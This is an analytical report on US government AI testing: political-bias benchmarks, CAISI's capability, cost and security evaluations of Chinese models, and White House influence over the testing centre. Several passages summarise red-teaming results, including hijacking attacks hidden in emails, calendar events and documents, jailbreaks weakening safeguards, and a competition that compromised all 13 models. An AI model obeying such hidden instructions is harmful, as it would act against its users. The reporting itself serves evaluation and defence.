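CAISI has no documented role in checking American models for ideological bias. The order and the memo name neither CAISI nor NIST. Trump required OMB to consult the heads of federal procurement policy, GSA and the White House science office, but not the Commerce Secretary. The March draft clause mentions NIST only as the publisher of the AI Risk Management Framework, which vendors' documentation was supposed to follow.

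OMB's memo does not govern agencies that develop general methods for testing AI, as opposed to testing a model for a particular use. CAISI develops such methods, so the memo doesn't require it to build the principles into its benchmarks, although NIST had already asked outside partners to work on "ideological bias" in its research agreement of March 2025.

NIST may still take on a supporting role. Schlenoff mentioned plans, in slides on NIST's AI programs, to give agencies more advice on using the risk framework to implement OMB guidance, but did not specify which guidance. GSA could also ask CAISI for help without changing the final clause, which refers only to "the Government" as the tester.

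CAISI, which has engineers and sometimes publishes its methods, evaluates bias in Chinese models, the less contentious half of the subject because few American officials will defend Beijing's account of Tiananmen. Contracting offices handle bias in American models, which divides American voters. This arrangement spares CAISI from reporting to a Secretary on the politics of American chatbots, but it may not prevent political steering. Contracting officers also work for political appointees, and they have less expertise and less of a scientific reputation to lose.

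### The risk framework and a word it doesn't contain

The Action Plan gave NIST one domestic task, which was to revise the risk framework and eliminate references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* summarizes trustworthy AI as, among other things, reliable, secure, transparent and fair, with harmful bias managed. The guide divides the work of making AI trustworthy into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. A bank considering a model to screen loan applications would assign responsibility for it, identify whom it could hurt, test for those harms, and then decide whether to fix the model or drop it.

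The framework does not mention misinformation, which NIST covered in a separate 2024 companion on generative AI under the heading of information integrity. One of the framework's recommended outcomes does concern diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risks. The closest passage to climate concerns the environmental impact of training and running models. Whoever drafted the instruction may have been thinking of NIST's AI publications in general, or of NIST's reputation.

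A literal revision would therefore be short and leave the framework's treatment of fairness unchanged. The bank would still have to test whether its model rejects qualified applicants of one race more often than another. A broader revision could weaken that requirement, since the line between "harmful bias" and "DEI" is as unclear here as in the executive order. In August 2026, a year after the instruction, NIST's website still carried the 2023 text with a notice that a revision was in progress.

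This direction comes closer to dictating a publication's contents than any other the plan gives NIST. Because it was public, anyone can compare the old text with the new one when it appears. The effect could go beyond NIST, because companies and agencies use the framework as a reference, as GSA did in its March draft.

### Three ways to measure slant

Researchers and companies have developed several tests of political slant, and they don't measure the same thing.

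#### Asking people

The simplest way to check models for bias is to ask readers. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers by different models to the same political question and asked which way the answers leaned. They used 24 models and 30 questions and collected 180,126 judgments. Respondents perceived nearly all the leading models as leaning left. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left slant in nearly all the answers. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, readers found the answers more neutral, and Republicans became somewhat more interested in using the models.

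That is good evidence that the administration's complaint isn't only a Republican grievance. An advantage of the method is that no expert has to define neutrality. But readers judge an answer by comparing it with what they already think, so if most of the public is wrong about a fact, a correct answer will look slanted. The result also depends on who the readers are, so the same answers could be rated centrist in Massachusetts and far left in Wyoming.

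#### Paired prompts

Anthropic published a test in November 2025 that doesn't rely on public opinion. Testers send a model two requests that differ only in political direction, such as one for an essay in favor of stricter gun laws and one for an essay against them. A second language model compares the two answers for depth, quality and willingness to help, regardless of any position the tested model holds on the issue. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a joke or a lecture for the other fails that pair.

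Anthropic tested models for even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 got 96, Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 got 95 and 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 89 and Meta's Llama 4 got 66. Anthropic had a conflict of interest, since it wrote the test and used Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader, although Google's and xAI's models scored higher than either of its own. Anthropic also tried other graders, and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of cases, while human graders agreed with each other on 85 percent. The differences among the top four models are smaller than the disagreement between graders, so their order means little, but Llama 4 scored too far below the rest for that disagreement to explain.

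The two methods can give very different results for the same company. Americans in the 2025 survey rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, behind OpenAI's, yet Grok came second for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. The versions of Grok were different, which may explain some of the gap. But a model can also help both sides equally with essays and still lean left when it answers a plain question.

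#### Scoring the tone of an answer

OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from a charged liberal wording to a charged conservative one. A grader model scores every answer from 0 to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of its earlier models, and that charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

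OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. The figure covers all answers, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in 50 concerned politics, 0.01 percent of the total would be 0.5 percent of the political answers. That is still low, but a purchaser would need the rate for political answers, which OpenAI's headline figure obscured.

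Under OMB's memo, an agency could accept any of these as a vendor's evidence, including a test that the vendor designed and graded alone. *InfoOps Bench* found that DeepSeek's models helped far less with requests critical of China, and the same test could be run with requests critical of the US government.

### The same answers under two definitions

A hypothetical purchase shows how much the definition matters. An agency tests a chatbot with ten pairs of requests about race and law. In each pair, one request is for the strongest liberal case on a question, such as whether colleges may consider an applicant's race, and the other is for the strongest conservative case. The two essays in every pair are equally long, well argued and free of sneering.

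A first examiner uses paired prompts. All ten pairs are even, and the model scores 100 percent.

A second examiner checks the 20 essays for concepts that the executive order counts as DEI. Eight of the ten liberal essays rely on systemic racism or unconscious bias, since those are among the standard arguments for that side. The examiner flags those eight, or 40 percent of the total, and concludes that the model is heavily influenced by DEI. The vendor can reply that the order exempts judgments that the user prompted, which would reduce the violations to zero. But GSA left that exception out of the ban in its March draft.

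Suppose the vendor retrains the model to avoid those concepts, so that it refuses the eight liberal requests or answers them weakly. The second examiner then finds no violations, but the first finds that only two of the ten pairs are even and scores the model at 20 percent. As long as the liberal case depends on concepts that the second examiner counts as violations, no model can satisfy both examiners, and the agency will find whichever kind of bias its examiner was told to count.

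The order's principles can also conflict. A truthful model asked for the best case that Donald Trump won the 2020 election and the best case that Joe Biden did should not write two equally convincing essays. A paired test that included this question would penalize the model for being right. Any sensible test would leave such questions out, but then someone has to decide which disputes have a correct answer, and Trump, who signed the order, disputes the correct answer to this one.

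### Whether a published definition solves the problem

The strongest critics of the purchasing rules start from this freedom to choose. EPIC (2026), a privacy group writing with three other organizations, objected that the June draft left terms like "objectivity" undefined and let the government assess compliance with its own benchmarks. Together, these give officials wide discretion over which models comply. Because a vendor that fails can lose its contract and pay for the removal, developers have a reason to adapt their models to the wishes of whichever administration is in office, even if no official falsifies a score.

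Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the four groups, considers the final clause much less dangerous because GSA cut so much of it. But Anex-Ries told Will that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "objectivity" broadly and try to coerce a vendor.

The best answer to the critics is that every test needs a definition of bias, and a published definition can be checked. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so a competitor who suspects the company of favoring itself can rerun the test with a different grader. If GSA published a benchmark that counted only left-wing dogmas, its critics could write an equivalent one for right-wing dogmas, run both on the same models and publish the results together, so that readers wouldn't have to trust either party. People would still disagree politically about neutrality, but they could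 all read the questions in dispute.

This works only if the definition is published, and the rules are weakest on publication. GSA may have the same good reason for secrecy as CAISI, which keeps some benchmarks private so that developers can't train on them. The usual compromise is to publish the scoring rules and some sample questions and withhold the rest. In its June draft, GSA instead promised to reveal a benchmark only when the agency cited bias as grounds for acting against a vendor.

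That would help a company that had been punished and wanted to appeal, but it wouldn't help anyone find out when a company had heard an official was unhappy with its chatbot, changed the model and kept the contract. Nobody would have published a score, and if the company sold the same model to the public, its other customers would get the changed answers too.

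## Whether later test reports kept favoring American models

CAISI reported in September 2025 that American models were stronger, cheaper and safer than DeepSeek's. If a superior had arranged that result, later reports would probably have reached similar ones. CAISI went on to publish tests of five more Chinese models: Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and GLM-5.3 in September. The best American models kept their lead in capability, but CAISI's findings on cost and security changed.

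### Kimi K2 Thinking against open and closed models

CAISI ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight capability benchmarks and concluded that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. Kimi's scores were better than this summary suggests. The model beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks and scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on a set of 58 contest mathematics problems, 93.1 percent to 91.8, a difference of less than one problem.

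More surprisingly, Kimi outscored gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on seven of the eight benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.1 outscored it on six. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, Kimi solved 56 percent, V3.1 solved 55 and gpt-oss 43. Gpt-oss did better on the Cybench hacking exercises, solving 50 percent against 40 for each of the Chinese models. Anyone choosing a model to download would have found these scores more useful than NIST's September headline that DeepSeek lags behind American models. CAISI published the scores but said only that Kimi had improved on the previous best open-weight models.

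CAISI's summary plays down Kimi's progress in one sentence, calling the model "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Yet Kimi gained most in those two fields. It scored 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and about 7 points higher on each mathematics test, but only 1 point higher in software engineering. This looks like clumsy drafting, because the table directly below the sentence contradicts it.

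The adoption figures were better for the American side. In its first month, Kimi had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss had more than twice R1's downloads in the equivalent month.

### DeepSeek V4 and the eight-month gap

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It put V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months, with V4 near Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The two sides had used different benchmarks. CAISI's scores, in percent of tasks solved, were these:

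| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | V4's gap to GPT-5.5 in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 7 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 5 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 | 33 |
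| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 3 |

V4 scored within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks and at least 33 points lower on the other three. Two of those three, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, are not public. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite software tools in another programming language, and ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles.

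Few outsiders can repeat those tests, which was also a complaint about the September report. But several of the public tests have become too easy to separate strong models. Even OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini scored at least 90 percent on all three mathematics sets. The size of the hacking gap is uncertain because CAISI ran V4 on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard hacking exercises, and estimated the full score statistically.

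CAISI wrote that it had committed to the full set of benchmarks in advance and had not selected any based on results. But it announced this commitment in a chart caption, alongside the results, with no date or public record to check it against. The chart compares the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported with those from CAISI's set on which V4 lags, so readers need the full table to see the rest.

Even when benchmarks are fixed in advance, evaluators still have to decide how much each should count. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, so the single abstract reasoning test in the table counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. V4's average gap to GPT-5.5 is 20 points under that weighting and would be about 14 if each of the nine benchmarks counted equally. Neither choice is wrong, and no choice of weights could put V4 ahead, since GPT-5.5 won eight benchmarks and tied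 the ninth. The lag in months, the figure most people remember, depends more on the weights.

### What a gap of 460 points means

CAISI didn't simply average percentages to compare models. It borrowed a method from educational testing, item response theory, in which the models are students and the benchmark tasks are exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

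pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), come out as e to the power (θᵢ − δⱼ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, so the ratio depends only on the two abilities. CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean tenfold odds:

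odds ratio = 10^((R₁ − R₂) / 400).

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on this scale and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times (10^1.15) V4's. CAISI put the uncertainty of each score at 28 points, so the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 18. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

A fourteenfold difference in odds can describe the same results as a 20-point gap in average scores, even though it sounds far larger. In a hypothetical test with three tasks of difficulty 400, 1000 and 1600, a model rated 800 would solve them with probabilities of 91, 24 and 1 percent, for an average of 39. A model rated 1260 would have probabilities of 99, 82 and 12 percent, for an average of 64. Both models solve most easy tasks and fail most very hard ones, so they differ mainly on the middle task.

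The method can compare models that took partly different tests, which CAISI needs because it keeps replacing benchmarks. The drawback is that each model gets a single ability estimate across all subjects. V4 is better at mathematics than at hacking, and its estimate of 800 is a compromise between the two that depends on CAISI's weights. An official who wanted a larger American lead could get one by arguing for different weights, without changing any test score. Because CAISI published its weighting rule, its formula and the table, outsiders can at least see where different weights would have changed the result.

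### Caching and the cheaper model

The V4 report reversed the cost result from September 2025, when CAISI had found GPT-5 mini 35 percent cheaper than V3.1. V4 cost less than its American reference model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI said it had excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. That model's ability score of 749 was close to V4's. The rule therefore selected the most competitive American model for the comparison.

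The cost comparison depends heavily on caching. An agent working on a long task sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and the host can store the part it has already processed and charge less for it. DeepSeek's discount for cached text was much deeper than OpenAI's. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million new input tokens and $0.0145 per million cached ones for V4, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $0.075 for GPT-5.4 mini. Output cost $3.48 per million tokens on V4 and $4.50 on GPT-5.4 mini.

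Consider a task that takes 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens on either model. If 90 percent of the input comes from the cache, V4 costs 180,000 × $0.0145 + 20,000 × $1.74 + 10,000 × $3.48, all divided by a million, which is $0.072. The same sum for other cases gives:

| Share of input from the cache | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.383 | $0.195 | GPT-5.4 mini, by 49% |
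| 90% | $0.072 | $0.074 | V4, by 2% |
| 95% | $0.055 | $0.067 | V4, by 18% |

V4 and GPT-5.4 mini cost the same when about 89 percent of the input is cached. Using the same published prices, a tester who assumed no caching would have reported that the American model costs half as much, while one who assumed 95 percent caching would have reported that the Chinese model costs less. The comparison also depends on the task. A hard mathematics question might use 1,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, mostly for the model's reasoning, which would cost $0.037 on V4 and $0.046 on GPT-5.4 mini without caching.

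CAISI compared what each model cost to run on tasks that both solved, so it didn't need to assume equal token counts. It left out PortBench, because its cost method can't yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. These are ordinary reasons, but with only seven benchmarks, two more could have changed the tally. The reversal since September is strong evidence that no standing instruction required the American model to come out cheaper, since CAISI could have produced that result through several respectable choices of method and made none of them.

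### GLM-5.2 and the attacks that failed

CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June 2026. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5.2 overall, about six months behind, and with Opus 4.6 at hacking, about four months behind. The "probably" is justified because GLM-5.2 outscored V4 on six of the eight benchmarks run on both models, but mostly by a point or two.

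CAISI took care to get good scores from GLM-5.2. It ran the model in the compressed form that Z.ai seems to offer users and checked its setup by reproducing two of the company's own results. On the mathematics benchmarks, it used a prompt that Z.ai had published for the purpose and noted that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. A tester who wanted a Chinese model to score poorly could have used a standard prompt instead without seeming unfair.

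Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The security results differ most from those of September 2025. CAISI picked the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each combination of four malicious goals and three hiding places (emails, calendar events and documents), and tried it on GLM-5.2. None succeeded. Because Z.ai may have trained the model against these public attacks, CAISI also used an automated system that keeps generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. These results show how risky it was for GovCon Exec's *NIST Review* to announce the September results under a headline about "Chinese AI models" when CAISI had tested only DeepSeek's.

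GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused to build working exploits in ten longer tasks without openly malicious wording, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI hedged its favorable finding twice, writing that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" against hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but it stated without qualification that the model's safeguards allow help with exploits. The evidence for the favorable finding may have been thinner, because CAISI ran the automated attacks on only one goal and one hiding place.

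Two choices in the test setup help the American models. CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the companies' filters switched off, but ran the security and safeguard tests on American models with the filters on, as the public gets them. Each choice is sensible, because the capability tests measure the most a model can do and the other tests measure what a customer is exposed to. But no member of the public can use an American model that has both the hacking score and the safety score in the report. GLM-5.2's results all come from one configuration, without extra filters. CAISI disclosed this difference in an appendix, where few readers of the summary will look.

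CAISI (2026) completed the assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so somebody edited it after 8 July. Updating a market value is harmless, and nine days is a short interval for a government report, but the date on a CAISI report does not prove that its text was final by then.

### Results that a second government shares

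The UK AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 separately and found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks and to the slightly older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks, which puts it four to seven months behind the frontier. CAISI's estimate for hacking is at the low end of that range, so the comparison gives no sign that Commerce officials shaded the figure against the Chinese model.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later, before the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the weights. The institutes ran only a selection of hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

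One test simulated a company network in which an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. If Kimi and the best closed model were equally good, a split as uneven as one and seven would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time. The network had no active defenders, so completing the attack doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-run company.

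In the other test, ExploitBench, models write attacks on 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Six days earlier, CAISI had published a score of 21 for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. Neither document explains the three-point difference, which may come from a change in settings. A gap of two or three points between two models may therefore not reflect a real difference between them.

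British staff had their own data and no reason to protect an American Secretary, so a false number in the joint assessment would have required their cooperation or silence. That makes its measurements harder to slant than those in anything CAISI publishes alone. The institutes still chose to test a Chinese model, and the American models appear in the results mostly as an unnamed group of leaders.

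The checks for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, came from private companies. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI assessed the model's hacking ability on 17 September and called it the most capable open-weight model in that field. In Anthropic's own tests, described in the same paper, simple techniques that failed against Claude got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic sells a competing product and gains from a warning about an unsafe rival. But the security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest openly available model it had tested, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once but still trailed the leading models.

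### Which results would please an administration

Using the later reports to check for political influence assumes that a political superior would want Chinese models to look bad. Lutnick evidently did in September 2025, when the message was that American AI dominates. But a strong result for a Chinese model can also be politically useful, as a reason to restrict Chinese technology or fund American technology.

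The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made this argument in a joint report in November. Its investigation found that American companies were turning to Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and close to the frontier in performance, and that the United States had no open-weight alternative as good at the price. The committee chairmen compared this with the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small carriers kept buying because it was affordable and it worked. Their first recommendation is to build an American alternative. CAISI's findings that V4 was cheap and GLM-5.2 strong would fit in such a report.

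High American scores can also have more than one political meaning. On ExploitBench, the most capable models in the joint test exploited an average of 20 of the 41 flaws to run any code they liked on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while Kimi K3 did so with none. A Secretary could present this as dominance, but it would be equally fair to conclude that American companies make the most effective hacking tools CAISI has tested.

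Only some of the later findings count strongly against political steering. The best evidence is three results that did not favor American models. No public attack hijacked GLM-5.2, Kimi was barely political in Spanish and Arabic, and V4 cost less than its American counterpart soon after CAISI had reported the opposite about V4's predecessor. The finding that American models lead in capability is weak evidence either way, because honest and politically obedient testers would both have published it. British tests confirm that lead.

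### American models as the subject

CAISI has published some unwelcome findings about American products. The most important came from the public hijacking competition, where participants successfully attacked all 13 models at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way around. This suggests that attackers gain the most by studying the best-defended model and reusing the method on others.

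The security company Gray Swan hosted this competition, and CAISI helped analyze the results, along with the British institute and several developers. The involvement of these other groups would have made the result hard to suppress. CAISI's own article does not name the 13 models or give their rates, though it names DeepSeek when it repeats the September findings. It presents the unfavorable results for American models as a fact about AI in general.

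Much of the other work on American models takes place under agreements with their developers. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI reported that its work with NIST had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft presents its agreements with CAISI and the British institute as a way to build public trust in advanced AI. Such agreements can make a product safer without giving the public any figures to compare. A developer that provides a model without its filters will also want a say in what is published, for good reasons such as keeping a flaw private until it is fixed.

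In NIST's list of CAISI publications through December 2026, every report on a particular model since the office was renamed covers a Chinese one. The entry on American developers describes collaborating with them, as the AI Action Plan had asked. An older entry, from when the office was the AI Safety Institute, reports a pre-release test of an American model done jointly with the British, so the office's staff know how to write such reports.

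Of the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026, only three had appeared as public reports on particular models since the renaming. The public reports are good evidence about whether someone dictated the numbers for Chinese models, and they suggest that nobody did so consistently. They don't show what the unpublished evaluations found, and the press has reported a halt to publication. Five honest reports on Chinese models could come from an independent laboratory, or from one that tests American models just as honestly but may publish only the Chinese results.

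The published reports partly test American models, because each one needs them for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report lists ExploitBench scores of 57 percent for Mythos Preview, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 38 percent for Opus 4.8. It also shows that Opus 4.8 solved 48 percent of the CTF-Archive hacking exercises, against 71 percent for GPT-5.5. American companies have reason to dislike some of those figures. But CAISI reports them only when a Chinese developer releases something worth testing, and it chooses the American models that suit the comparison. An American model with serious faults and no close Chinese rival might never appear in a report.

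## Halted reports, replaced directors and White House reporting

Officials can influence a testing body without changing its scores, by choosing who runs it and whether its results are published. Around the end of 2024, NIST's AI testers finished a study that the agency never released. In 2026, CAISI had three heads between April and July, reportedly lost permission to publish for a while, and was then reportedly asked to report to the White House. Some of these events are on the record, but the explanations for them come mostly from unnamed sources.

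| Event | Date | Strongest evidence | What rests on unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST withholds a finished red-teaming study | By January 2025 | A participant's own account | The motive |
| The White House removes Collin Burns as director | April 2026 | Press reports, repeated in a letter from Congress | The motive |
| White House officials pause CAISI's public reports | June 2026 | None on the record | The order, its terms and its reasons |
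| Chris Fall resigns as director | July 2026 | Named Commerce spokespeople | The claim that the job was always temporary |
| The government withholds its testing framework | From August 2026 | A refusal letter from a White House office | Nothing essential |
| The administration renames CAISI | Autumn 2026 | NIST's own pages | Nothing |
| Staff are asked to report informally to a White House office | By November 2026 | None on the record | The request itself |

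### A study NIST never released

In fall 2024, NIST invited outsiders to attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, an exercise known as red-teaming. They got some systems to disclose personal data or give guidance for cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarizes an August 2025 Wired story. They also found some categories in NIST's framework too vague to be useful. NIST never published their report.

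There is little doubt about that last point, because a participant confirmed it in a post on a Williams College website, *unofficial publication* (2025). The participant noted that it was January 2025 and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

The motive is less certain. Several people told Wired that officials had held the findings back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If so, the officials acted on a guess about what the new administration would dislike, and no one in it had to give an order. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too, and compared this to the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. Officials may also have held the report back because it found fault with the agency's own framework, which would be awkward under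 any president.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the same kind of exercise, as The Decoder points out. If officials did fear that the new administration would object to red teaming, they misjudged it. By July the findings were at least half a year old, and the companies whose systems had failed could have used them sooner.

### Collin Burns's four days as director

Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer, which attributes the decision partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that many people believed the same about the motive, and cited a Washington Post story of 24 April on the firing.

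The explanation is plausible because the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In July a Commerce Department official said the department had always meant the appointment of Burns's successor to be temporary. That would make sense if the department had unexpectedly lost its director and needed a stand-in, but it doesn't explain why Burns had to go.

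A reasonable argument against appointing him is that CAISI tests Anthropic's models, and a director who had recently worked at the company might favor his old colleagues or seem to. But a past job at a leading AI company evidently didn't disqualify people in general, since Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety that summer. A director does, however, have more power over what the center publishes than the head of AI safety.

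By law, the Commerce Secretary appoints NIST's staff. If press accounts are right, the White House overruled the department's choice of director within a week, which is the clearest case of direct White House control over who runs the center.

Burns's removal had no visible effect on the next report. One week after the Post's story, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, reporting that the Chinese model was mostly cheaper than its American counterpart. CAISI had run the tests in April, so the staff may have finished most of the work before Burns left. Even so, somebody approved the release of an unwelcome result just after the White House had shown it could dismiss a director at will.

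Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, the part of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The press had already covered the agreements, so the deletion hid little, but it removed an official description of the terms on which CAISI gets access to unreleased American models. Those terms affect what the center may publish about the models.

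### The order to pause public reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary, the Journal named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the directive. Asked about it, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called Trump's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort", a reply that neither confirmed nor denied the directive.

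Cairncross heads a White House office and is outside CAISI's formal chain of command. The order also came three weeks before the current NIST director, Arvind Raman, took office.

Trump had signed the executive order, number 14409, on 2 June. It lets companies voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release; an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, described the order's other main provisions in a letter to the White House. Trump told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to set up "a classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking ability. The same officials decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

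CAISI had been testing models for hacking ability since 2024, and some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. The Journal considered the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The pause therefore looks at least partly like the result of a contest between offices, which Lutnick's department lost. Nobody has reported that a particular finding provoked it. The pause withholds the results either way, but an official who wants control of a subject, unlike one who wants to suppress a finding, may be quite content for the tests to continue. Transformer's two sources said that the tests continued.

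Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", and sent Lutnick a copy. The press release four days later, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), is blunter than the letter. Budd, a Republican, found the story credible enough to act on, and he addressed his letter to the White House rather than to the department that runs the center. But he cited the Journal as his source for the pause, so his letter doesn't independently confirm it.

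### What CAISI published after the pause

The claim that CAISI stopped publishing seems to conflict with NIST's website, which carries a CAISI assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 dated 8 July 2026. According to CAISI's notice, NIST posted it on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's story. Z.ai had released the model on 16 June, so CAISI did all the testing after the reported order. Two more reports followed the GLM-5.2 assessment.

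| Public report | Released | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | 73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | 140 |
| *Journal reports the pause* | *9 June 2026* | |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | 77 |
| Kimi K3, with the British institute | 23 July 2026 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 17 September 2026 | 56 |

CAISI published three reports on Chinese models in the eight months before the story and three in the 100 days after it. The 77-day gap between the V4 and GLM-5.2 reports is well within its usual range, so the publication dates alone don't show that there was a pause.

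One explanation is that the order to pause covered only American models. This fits everything published since, as well as the executive order, whose new testing process depends on companies volunteering their models before release, which a Chinese developer is unlikely to do. But such an order would have had almost nothing to stop, because CAISI had not published any report on a particular American model since its renaming in June 2025. Budd apparently understood the pause more broadly, since the examples he gave of valuable CAISI research were its two reports on DeepSeek.

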